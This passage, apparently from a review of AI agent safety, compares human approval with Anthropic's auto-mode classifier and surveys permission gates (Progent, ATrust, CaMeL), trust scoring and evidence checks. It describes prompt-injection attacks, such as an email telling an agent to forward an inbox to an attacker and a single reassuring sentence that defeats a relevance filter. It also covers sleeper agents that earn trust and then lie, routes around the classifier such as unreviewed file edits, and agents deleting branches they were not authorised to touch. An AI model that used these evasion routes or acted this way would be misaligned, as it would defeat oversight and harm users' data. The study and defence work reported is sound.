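Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the main comparison between human approval and an automatic classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

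The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic paid for this study and sells the product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would do on a system she knows. The decline during sessions is better evidence, since approval fatigue would cause such a decline.

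Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the rates don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but auto mode was not yet the default, and the people who chose it may have had different tasks or habits, which could explain some or all of the difference.

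### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

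That held-out result is good evidence that the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks it had used to strengthen the classifier. Neither result measures whether the stricter classifier blocks more harmless work.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. We can learn little from this test about how much auto mode contributed, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

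OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, shows more clearly what an automatic reviewer can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time in its own reviewing mode. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test leaves out the protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since the test. No attack on Claude succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in as many as about 4% of similar scenarios. Repeating each scenario doesn't remove that uncertainty, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that a researcher named Rehberger reported a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode in August 2026, based on a handful of runs.

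### Ambiguous requests

Ordinary requests can be harder for the classifier than attacks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently of Anthropic on 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to colleagues. A model compared each change the agent attempted with fixed rules that determined which targets the user had authorised. A person rechecked 50 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 44.

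| Route of the action | Unauthorised actions | Of these, allowed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit, no review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for removing a stored file was missing, the agent often deleted the file's entry from the project file that listed the stored items. Auto mode treats this as a routine edit and does not send it to the classifier, on the reasoning that developers can review and undo edits to their code. That reasoning is weaker if the file controls a live system. According to the current documentation, such edits are still exempt.

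The unreviewed edits explain only part of the 81.0%, since the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review. The actions it allowed included 17 of the 22 unauthorised branch deletions, even though Anthropic cites vague requests to clean up branches as an example of what auto mode is meant to catch. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a difference of four tasks, with each setup run only once.

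Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests contain different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work in which the agent had accidentally gone too far. The stress test deliberately puts forbidden targets next to permitted ones, and it counts actions that the classifier never saw. The commands in Anthropic's tester study were obviously dangerous, so the classifier could judge them from the text alone. But a command to cancel job 4819 looks just like one to cancel job 4812, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that show who owns each job.

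None of these rates is therefore a general miss rate for auto mode. Conditions are likely to be closer to the stress test for a team whose agents manage shared servers than for one whose agents write code in a private project. The stress test is also limited because it used one model, simulated tools and the April 2026 version of the classifier.

### Which decisions suit a person?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. The gap suggests that people engage with plans, and they have good reason to. A plan arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. Asking the user which branches count as old, for example, would settle the point that the classifier most often gets wrong. The gap doesn't prove that people judge plans more accurately than single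 actions, because most single actions are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

People should also decide on rare actions with serious consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system whose agents help scientists run computing workflows, lets agents edit files in the user's workflow folders freely. But it always requires the user's confirmation before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Claude Code users can require similar confirmation with an ask rule. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such review is compatible with the tester study if the reviewer sees a few important requests instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

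Asking a person may also be better than refusing when the stakes are high. In the stress test, the classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised actions on low-impact targets and 34.8% on high-impact ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues suggest requesting confirmation for authorised actions on high-impact targets. That would help with false alarms but not with the unauthorised actions that the classifier misses.

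A good record with one kind of action is weak grounds for dropping the human check on another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show whether the agent can safely replace passwords. It also criticises a proposed rule that would widen authority once people approve about 95% of actions unchanged, since no measurement supports that number. Claude Code users now approve 97% of prompts, so an agent could also pass the 95% mark through approval fatigue, with reviewers approving actions they haven't read.

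The same fatigue matters when a person makes the final decision. In the tester study, if the testers had been able to overrule every block, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13%) would have stayed blocked, because those were the only ones that both the tester and the classifier rejected. If the testers had instead reviewed the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught six more, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired reviewer therefore adds very little as a second check, and can undo most of the classifier's blocks if a click is enough to overrule them.

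Claude Code limits this loss by prompting only after repeated blocks. Users may also read a prompt that follows three refusals more carefully than the fiftieth routine request, though none of these tests measured that. But if the user carelessly approves even once, Claude Code runs the blocked action and switches auto mode back on, whereas in an unattended session the action stays blocked. A safer handover would keep the action blocked by default and require the user to name what they are approving, such as the exact branches to delete, as soft denials already do.

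## How can an agent's permissions and trust change as a task unfolds?

A user who approves one named deletion has allowed only that deletion, whereas a permission can cover many actions, including some that nobody foresaw when the task began.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks an agent to do whatever is listed in a certain to-do email. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. It then learns from the list that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now also has to read the inbox, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message. One message in the inbox contains an injected instruction to forward everything to eve@evil.com.

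If the starting permissions cover only the search, the agent can't finish the task. If they cover every tool, the agent can send the inbox to Eve and still post the summary, so the user may not notice anything wrong. Someone who had already read the to-do list could write a suitable fixed set of permissions, but the system has only the user's request to work from.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a trust-authorisation mismatch, in which an agent keeps the same permissions while its reliability changes. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or, after an injection, to collect password-reset links. They also offer a proof that no program can verify in advance that an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. Even if the proof applies to real agents, it is a weak argument against fixed permissions, because a gate outside the model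 can refuse a forbidden call when the agent makes it, without predicting the agent's behaviour. The email example is more persuasive, since a gate that checks only the tool's name would allow both uses.

### Progent: permissions as rules that can change

Progent puts a deterministic gate between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. The gate applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. In the to-do example, the rules then change as follows:

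1. The first rules allow one search, for the email that the user named.
2. The to-do list arrives, and the model proposes adding the three tools it calls for. This widens the permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The Slack lookup returns the name "alice". The model restricts Slack messages to that recipient, and the change takes effect at once because it only narrows the permissions.
4. The inbox arrives with the injected instruction. If the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, that is another widening, and the approver can refuse it. The old rules stay in force and the gate blocks the message to Eve.

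A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether a proposed rule change is a widening. The change is a narrowing only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow. Swapping one tool for another counts as a widening because the new rules allow at least one call that the old ones did not. Even if the model is wrong or manipulated, it can't add a permission without approval.

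The approver can be a person, a rule for each tool, or a setting that accepts or denies every expansion of the agent's permissions. When Progent blocks a tool call, the agent normally receives the reason and a reminder of the original task, and can try something else. Developers can also have Progent stop the task or ask the user. An organisation can add permanent rules that take priority over anything the model writes.

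Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects malicious instructions into simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers report that on both benchmarks the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

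These figures come from a setting in which the approver accepted every widening of the rules. They therefore show that a model can write tight rules, but not how much the approval step helps. The first set of rules, without any updates, had already cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

### ATrust: admitting evidence piece by piece

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) changes what the agent relies on rather than what it may do. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table on a website, using login details from a local file. The web page contains booking information the agent needs and an injected instruction. A defence that trusts only the user's request blocks the login details because they came from a file, while one that discards the whole page removes the booking information along with the attack.

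ATrust keeps a trust boundary, the collection of information that may guide the agent's decisions. At first it contains only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model trained for this purpose splits the result into self-contained pieces and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task, given what the boundary already contains. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to the boundary. It leaves out the rest, whether hostile or just irrelevant, and the task continues without them.

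No person approves these additions, and the model judges each piece of evidence by its relevance, not by who wrote it. Adding evidence still made the agent safer than fixing the boundary based only on the user's request. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks, 14.04% of attacks succeeded against the fixed version with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3.61% against the full version. The fixed version also completed slightly fewer tasks under attack (42.58% vs. 46.20%). Zhang and Lu attribute this to the accumulated evidence, which they say helps the model judge what arrives next.

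The training matters a great deal. When GPT-4o-mini did the same job without that training, 23.74% of attacks succeeded, and with the much larger Qwen3-Coder the figure was 35.06%. An attacker can also easily fake relevance. Adding one sentence before each injection, saying that the sources below were all trusted and useful, raised the attack success rate from 3.61% to 12.11%, which is still far below the 50.19% for an undefended agent.

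### CaMeL: following each value to its destination

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks the data itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a short plan to read the messages in a chat channel, find Bob's email address in them, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

One language model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a small program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns the address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

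An injected message in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It can still make the second model return the attacker's address. That address is labeled as coming from channel messages, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the agent from sending to it. The policy would also stop the agent if the address really were Bob's, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

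Labels also have to carry over when an agent processes data, or summarising a document could remove them. In the scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues add to CaMeL, a value computed from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a related system, FIDES, which tracks separate labels for confidentiality and integrity as data moves through the agent. Somebody has to label the data sources in advance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, explains why such systems track influence as well as content. For example, an email address is harmless as text but can be dangerous if an untrusted source was able to choose it.

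Developers write CaMeL's policies before a task begins, and nobody widens a permission during it. A refusal can therefore come late. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, and the plan omits that step, CaMeL detects the omission only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs and sends the faulty sequence back to the planning model, which can add the missing approval. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some of the language's features, such as the way errors redirect a program, make firm guarantees about data flow difficult.

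### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Zhang and Lu ran CaMeL and ATrust on the same two benchmarks. These are their results with GPT-4o:

| | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.71% | 61.31% | 37.80% | 55.52% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 33.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
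| ATrust | 1.21% | 66.84% | 4.37% | 61.13% |

CaMeL's zero scores on AgentDyn may be due to the many tasks there that depend on legitimate instructions the agent finds along the way, which a plan written from the user's request alone can't include. The to-do email task is one example. But ATrust's developers made the comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own system than to tune CaMeL.

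ATrust doesn't always improve task completion. With Claude 3.5 Haiku on AgentDojo, it lowered completion under attack from 61.46% to 54.93%. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo isn't comparable with ATrust's 1.21%, because the undefended GPT-4o agents in the two studies had different attack success rates and Progent's evaluation left out two of the benchmark's attacks.

Most of these experiments used models from 2024, which are easy to attack. Without a defence, attacks on the newer Kimi-K2.5 succeeded only 8.32% of the time on AgentDojo, leaving less for a defence to prevent. CaMeL stopped those attacks too, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 82.41% to 41.61%.

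### When agents rely on one another

Agents in a group use each other's output, and some can ask others to act for them. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) addresses what earlier researchers named the trust-vulnerability paradox. Agents that trust each other more complete more tasks, but they also disclose more than they should and gain access that no one authorised. An attacker can exploit this with a sleeper agent, which cooperates until the others trust it, then confidently tells them falsehoods while remaining just as agreeable.

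A single trust score based on cooperation would miss the change. Nipu and colleagues therefore keep five scores for each agent, covering the accuracy of its claims, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the agent's record on a series of checks. Recent checks count for more than old ones, and a failure counts *ω* times as much as a success. If an agent passes a steady share *ρ* of its checks, the score settles at

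*T* = *ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

With *ω* = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. Suppose the sleeper agent has 0.13 for accuracy and 0.75 for everything else, and a sensitive tool requires a combined score of at least 0.55. The decision then depends on how the system combines the five scores:

| Method | Combined score | Access to the tool |
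|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | Granted |
| Power mean with *p* = −6 | 0.17 | Refused |
| Weakest link (the lowest score) | 0.13 | Refused |

In an ordinary average, four good scores can hide one very bad one. Nipu and colleagues instead use the power mean, which raises each score to the power *p*, takes the weighted average and then raises the result to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is negative, the low scores dominate, and the further *p* falls below zero, the closer the result comes to the lowest score.

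Before combining the scores, the system also lowers any score that depends on a weak one. It multiplies the dependent score by 1 − *C*(1 − *T*), where *T* is the weak score and *C* is the strength of the dependence. With *C* = 0.5, an accuracy score of 0.13 reduces each of the others from 0.75 to about 0.42. In this example, even a plain average would then fall below 0.4, so the dependence rule alone would be enough to refuse access.

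The system recalculates the scores at every step. An agent gets or keeps permission to use a tool only if its combined score meets the tool's threshold and each individual score the tool requires meets its own threshold. When a score drops too low, the permission lapses automatically. The system can then try to repair the weak layer, for example by checking the agent's claims against outside knowledge.

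The central theorem covers a sleeper agent whose accuracy score has fallen to some low value *δ*. The combined score then can't exceed *κδ*, where *κ* is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/*p*. With five equal weights and *p* = −6, *κ* is about 1.31, so an accuracy score of 0.13 limits the combined score to 0.17, however agreeable the agent is. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every layer has a check that is informative, though it may be noisy.
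- Designers know which layers depend on which, and all the others depend on accuracy.
- Whoever deploys the system sets the thresholds for each tool.

The theorem's first assumption is the most demanding because it requires a check that detects confident falsehoods, and detecting them is the hard part of the problem.

Nipu and colleagues simulated one agent's scores rather than testing real agents. They drew random passes and failures, and lowered the agent's accuracy from about 90% to 30% after 80 steps. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop, but a sleeper agent could upload a confidential file in the first of those steps.

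The same speed could also make an honest agent lose its permission after a short run of bad luck. Under the paper's formula and settings, three failures in a row would lower an established accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.64, so the combined score can't have been far above 0.55 before the agent changed. The study doesn't measure how often honest agents would lose permission this way.

A trust score is of little use unless the system also considers the action the agent is attempting. Shi, Du and colleagues propose dividing the trust score by the action's risk. Risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The system allows the action if the ratio is high, refers it to the user if the ratio is middling, and blocks it if the ratio is low.

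They apply this to an AI phone whose agent reportedly got users' accounts frozen in December 2025 by tapping the screen at superhuman speed to buy tickets. They rate the user's instruction at 1.0, the tool at 0.9, the robotic tapping at 0.2 and the risk at 0.9. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, below their threshold of 1.2, so the system would block the tapping. But they chose these ratings after the event, so the example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

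### Fixed rules or rules that a model updates?

The main argument for fixed rules is accountability. In *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), the model only proposes actions, while the application that hosts it authorises them and keeps a record. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety. Fixed rules can be wrong, but because they don't change during the task, an investigator can find the rule that allowed an accident and correct it.

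Rules that a model updates fit the task better, as the to-do email shows, but they can also contain the model's errors. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its rules. The quality of the rules also depended on which model wrote them. In the Progent tests, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with every rule-writing model the researchers tried, but only the best model reduced the rate to 1%.

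Progent shows that rules that change during a task can keep some of the auditability of fixed ones. Its rules are explicit at any moment and it applies them deterministically, so an auditor can check whether a call was permitted. It is harder to reconstruct why the rules changed. A log of each change, the text that prompted it and who approved it would recover much of what fixed rules offer.

Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, makes a similar distinction between bounded agents, which stay within limits set in advance, and adaptive agents, which may go beyond those limits under explicit governance rules. She says neither kind may silently widen its limits. She considers bounded agents hard to control with present technology, and adaptive agents harder still.

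### Narrow freely, widen on trusted evidence

A natural compromise is to let a model narrow permissions on its own but require trusted evidence before it widens them. Progent comes close to this, and the approach seems to require little attention, because only 6% of rule updates in the AgentDojo tests widened permissions.

Narrowing an agent's permissions never gives it a new power, but it can remove one the agent needs. If the Slack lookup returned a forged name, Progent would change the allowed recipients from anyone to the attacker alone, and would do so automatically because this shrinks the set of permitted calls. The agent would then send the summary to the attacker, and restoring the right recipient would require approval. Similarly, if a model removed an upload agent's permission to call the scanner, the agent could not perform the required scan of the report. Permanent rules should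 therefore protect the tools that safeguards depend on, and the system should check any outside value that determines who receives data.

It is hard to define which evidence an agent should trust when widening its permissions. The to-do list and the instruction to write to Eve both arrived by email, so a rule that distrusts all email would stop the task. Relevance is a poor criterion, given how much one reassuring sentence weakened ATrust. A better one is whether the user pointed to the source. The user named the to-do email and asked the agent to follow it, but never gave that authority to the other messages in the inbox. The approver could get this information from labels like CaMeL's. An attacker might still tamper with the to-do list, so payments and new outside recipients should require the user's confirmation even when the user named the source.

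Progent's experiments give limited evidence about who should approve wider permissions. Shi, He and colleagues found that denying every widening stopped more attacks than accepting every one, but only 1.0% of attacks succeeded even when every widening was accepted, which leaves little room for improvement on AgentDojo. With human review the rate was 0%, but the researchers assumed a user who would reject a malicious address and never grant unrestricted payments. The testers in Anthropic's study were far less careful and approved most of the dangerous commands. Having fewer requests to read should help, though Shi, He and colleagues didn't measure how real users handle them.

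A failed tool call isn't enough evidence to widen an agent's permissions. When a tool fails, the agent may ask for a more powerful one, but the failure shows only that the first tool didn't work. Whoever approves the request still needs evidence that the user wants the new action, just as a provider may check a customer's identity before giving access to a stronger model.

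## How does an agent choose what to rely on for facts, and when should it switch?

An agent needs trusted evidence to widen a permission, and it also needs it for most of what it does with the permissions it already has. For example, an agent that ships orders for an online shop may be allowed to send a parcel, but it still needs the right address. It could take the address from the customer database or from a note it saved two months ago. Whichever it uses is its grounding source for that shipment.

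| Source | Use in the shipping task | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live tool output | The address in the customer database | The database is down, returns nothing or holds a wrong entry |
| Retrieved documents | The shop's rules on posting batteries | An old version is still in the index, or two versions disagree |
| Web search | A courier's list of countries it serves | Pages copy one another, go out of date or carry planted text |
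| Stored memory | A note of the address from an earlier session | The customer has moved, or an attacker got a false note saved |
| Learned knowledge | The usual format of a foreign postcode | It ends at the model's training date, and nobody can inspect where it came from |

What an agent should do about unreliable information depends on whether the information is missing, stale, contradictory or planted. If it is missing, the agent has to look elsewhere, though some agents invent a result instead. If it is stale, the agent needs a newer source, but finding one isn't always enough. On a benchmark of outdated memories cited in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, the best model reached only 55.2% accuracy even when the agent had retrieved the updated evidence.

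Sources can contradict each other without anyone having made a mistake. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses thirty invented patients for whom American imaging guidelines conflict with those of another country. More searching won't remove that conflict, because the agent has to know which country's rules apply. Preferring the newest source can make an agent more likely to rely on text planted by an attacker, who can publish a page today.

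### Answer, search again, change source or stop

Early systems for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searched once, put the best-matching passages into the prompt and had the model answer from them. Adaptive retrieval adds decisions about when to search and whether to use the results. Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide when to retrieve and to label whether each passage was relevant and supported its answer. Corrective RAG (Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a separate small model to grade the retrieved documents. If they were poor, the system discarded them and searched the web. If the grade was uncertain, it used both the documents and web results.

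An agent can apply the same idea at every step of a task:

1. Identify the fact that the next step needs.
2. Assess the evidence for it, including its age, its origin and anything that contradicts it.
3. If the evidence is good enough, answer or act.
4. If the source probably holds the fact but the search missed it, search again in different words.
5. If the source is down, outdated or unlikely to hold the fact, change source.
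6. If no affordable source settles the matter, abstain or ask a person, and state what is missing.

Agents can confuse the fourth step with the fifth. Rewording a query doesn't help when the source lacks the answer. For example, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a billing agent that can't classify an invoice because the supplier field is ambiguous. The agent keeps rereading the same text, but the answer is in a database it isn't connected to.

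*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) identifies four search habits: checking results across sources, weighing the sources' authority, adapting the search to what turns up, and recovering from mistakes. Models that did these things more often tended to perform better on three benchmarks. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may simply do more of everything.

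*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence. A separate verifier filtered misleading snippets out of the search results. Accuracy rose without any change to the answering model, so misleading snippets had caused at least some of the errors. Running the verifier every time took a lot of compute, so the researchers trained the agent to score the snippets itself.

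*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) lists several parts of the assessment in step 2: the source's identity, its past reliability, the quality of the present evidence, its independence from other evidence, and when the events it describes took place. An agent that always accepts the latest report or always keeps its first answer ignores most of these.

### How much proof does an action need?

Whether evidence is good enough also depends on what the agent is about to do with it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* uses as its main example a shipping address that the user gave an agent sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and the agent recorded a confidence of 0.72. The agent may be about to send routine printed documents there, or something valuable. Only the valuable parcel justifies checking the address, but a score based solely on the memory's age, source and confidence would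 be the same in both cases.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of memory. A relevant memory is related to the task, such as a note that the customer likes gift wrapping. An action-supporting memory, such as the address, has to be right for the action to be correct. An action-supporting memory is also critical if an error in it would materially change the loss. Ordinary retrieval finds relevant memories, but an agent should focus its checks on critical ones.

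The paper also proves that raising the stakes can change the best decision twice while the memory stays the same. An invented example shows how. There is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and holding the parcel costs $20. A check costs $1 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. If *L* is the loss from shipping to a wrong address, the expected costs are:

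- Ship without checking: 0.1*L*
- Check, then ship only if the check confirms the address: $4.60 + 0.01*L*
- Hold the parcel: $20

The $4.60 is the $1 check plus the expected cost of an 18% chance of having to hold the parcel. Shipping unchecked is cheapest when *L* is below about $51, and checking is cheapest between $51 and $1,540. Above $1,540, as with the most sensitive uploads, the risk is too high even after a favourable check, so the agent should hold the parcel without checking. A check that never made a mistake would remove this upper limit, as long as it cost less than $18.

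### Choosing the next check

The paper's system, AMV-Guard, first lists the premises of a proposed action, which are the facts that have to be true for it to succeed. It estimates the chance that each one is wrong and then calculates what each available check is worth:

value of a check = cost of the best decision now − (cost of the check + average cost of the best decision afterwards)

The benefit of a check comes entirely from the chance that its result will change what the agent does. On average, a check doesn't reduce the risk of the action, so its benefit can't be measured that way. In the shipping example, the check has an 82% chance of lowering the risk to 1.2% and an 18% chance of raising it to 50%, which averages out to the original 10%.

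AMV-Guard runs the check with the highest positive value, updates its estimates and calculates again. When no single check has a positive value, it looks two checks ahead, which matters for actions with more than one doubtful premise. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to send a message, which requires the stored phone number to be right and the mobile connection to be on. Each premise has an independent 20% chance of being false, and a perfect check of either costs $1. Sending the message costs $100 if either premise is false, and not sending it costs $15.

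Without checks, the expected loss from sending is $36, so the agent should not send. After one successful check, the expected loss is still $20, so it still should not send. If both checks succeed, which happens 64% of the time, the agent can send safely. Running the second check only if the first succeeds has an expected cost of $7.20, less than half the cost of giving up. A planner that looks only one check ahead would never run the first check, because it costs $1 and its result alone would not change the decision.

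The same effect appeared in experiments with ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools. Switching on the two-step lookahead raised the share of safe actions that the agent carried out from 17.0% to 100%. The agent carried out no harmful actions in either setting. The mean cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213, in units where the lowest cost of a check is 1. The one-step planner could also run several checks, so merely permitting a second one doesn't explain the improvement. That planner often skipped the first check because it calculated no benefit from running it.

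### Results in a controlled setting

The main ToolSandbox test compared AMV-Guard with simpler policies:

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Safe actions carried out | Mean cost of checking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100% | 0 | 68.23% |
| Run every usable check | 23.67% | 100% | 1.976 | 74.58% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 100% | 1.843 | 72.34% |
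| AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 1.219 | 73.91% |

The first column is a share of all the proposed actions that the gate could fairly judge. Running every check still let many harmful actions through because that policy didn't consider the risk remaining after the checks. Choosing the checks in advance was as safe as AMV-Guard but cost about 50% more, because the system couldn't use the result of one check to decide whether to run another. The zero covers only the gate's decisions. When planning mistakes such as choosing the wrong action were included, 7.03% of whole tasks ended in harm.

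In a separate test, the researchers kept the memory and the action fixed and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let no harmful actions through in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time.

The test conditions favoured the system. The researchers told it each check's cost and reliability, which developers seldom know in practice. They also changed the simulated world so often that two thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm. The system needed examples of right and wrong memories from the same environment to learn how far to trust its memories. When it instead used the recorded confidence figures directly, harmful actions made up 65.83% of the total, almost as large a share as with no gate.

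Results were weaker in other tests. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, 7.89% of the proposed actions were harmful and got through the gate, compared with 18.95% when the agent always acted. The agent completed 28.0% of tasks with the gate and 35.5% when it always acted. The AppWorld test used only the decision rule, not the part that lists premises. If that part misses a premise, the system can't check it. In a ToolSandbox test with unfamiliar types of tools and data, up to 15.19% of actions were harmful and got through.

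### When two sources disagree

AMV-Guard starts with reliability figures for its checks, but an agent often has only two conflicting documents and the names of their publishers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines how 13 open-weight models handle this situation. Each model saw two tables, attributed to invented sources, that differed in one detail about a person, building or organisation. These subjects were also invented, so the models had no learned knowledge of them.

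Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the models saw the same social media user's table twice, all 13 switched to favouring it over the government's. Repeating the table shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no new source. Naming two social media users above a single table, which did add a source, shifted it by only about 6 points.

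Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and telling it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. When Schuster and colleagues offered "can't be answered" as an option, most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. These results all come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons about its sources may do better.

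The order of the documents can matter as much as repetition. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, a model saw two versions of a medical guideline, one authentic and one with a single harmful change, and had to pick the more trustworthy. Over 10,500 decisions, the models picked the authentic version 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

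That average does not show how strongly the models preferred whichever version came first, which they chose in 72.7% of decisions. They picked the authentic guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. In about two thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent.

The models were much better at noticing labels than content, choosing a version marked as outdated only 11.9% of the time but one with a drug warning removed 61.7% of the time. Models built for reasoning did better, averaging 71.2%, but only three of the 21 models were of this kind. The test measured how well models choose between two texts without search tools or the option to decline, so a full clinical system could do better or worse.

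Omar and colleagues didn't test any remedies. One simple precaution would be to ask the question twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discard any choice that changes. This removes the effect of position, but not a consistent preference for the altered text. For guidelines, ordinary code could compare the retrieved copy with the one on the issuing body's website, which would catch a deleted warning without any medical judgement.

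### Three pages with one origin

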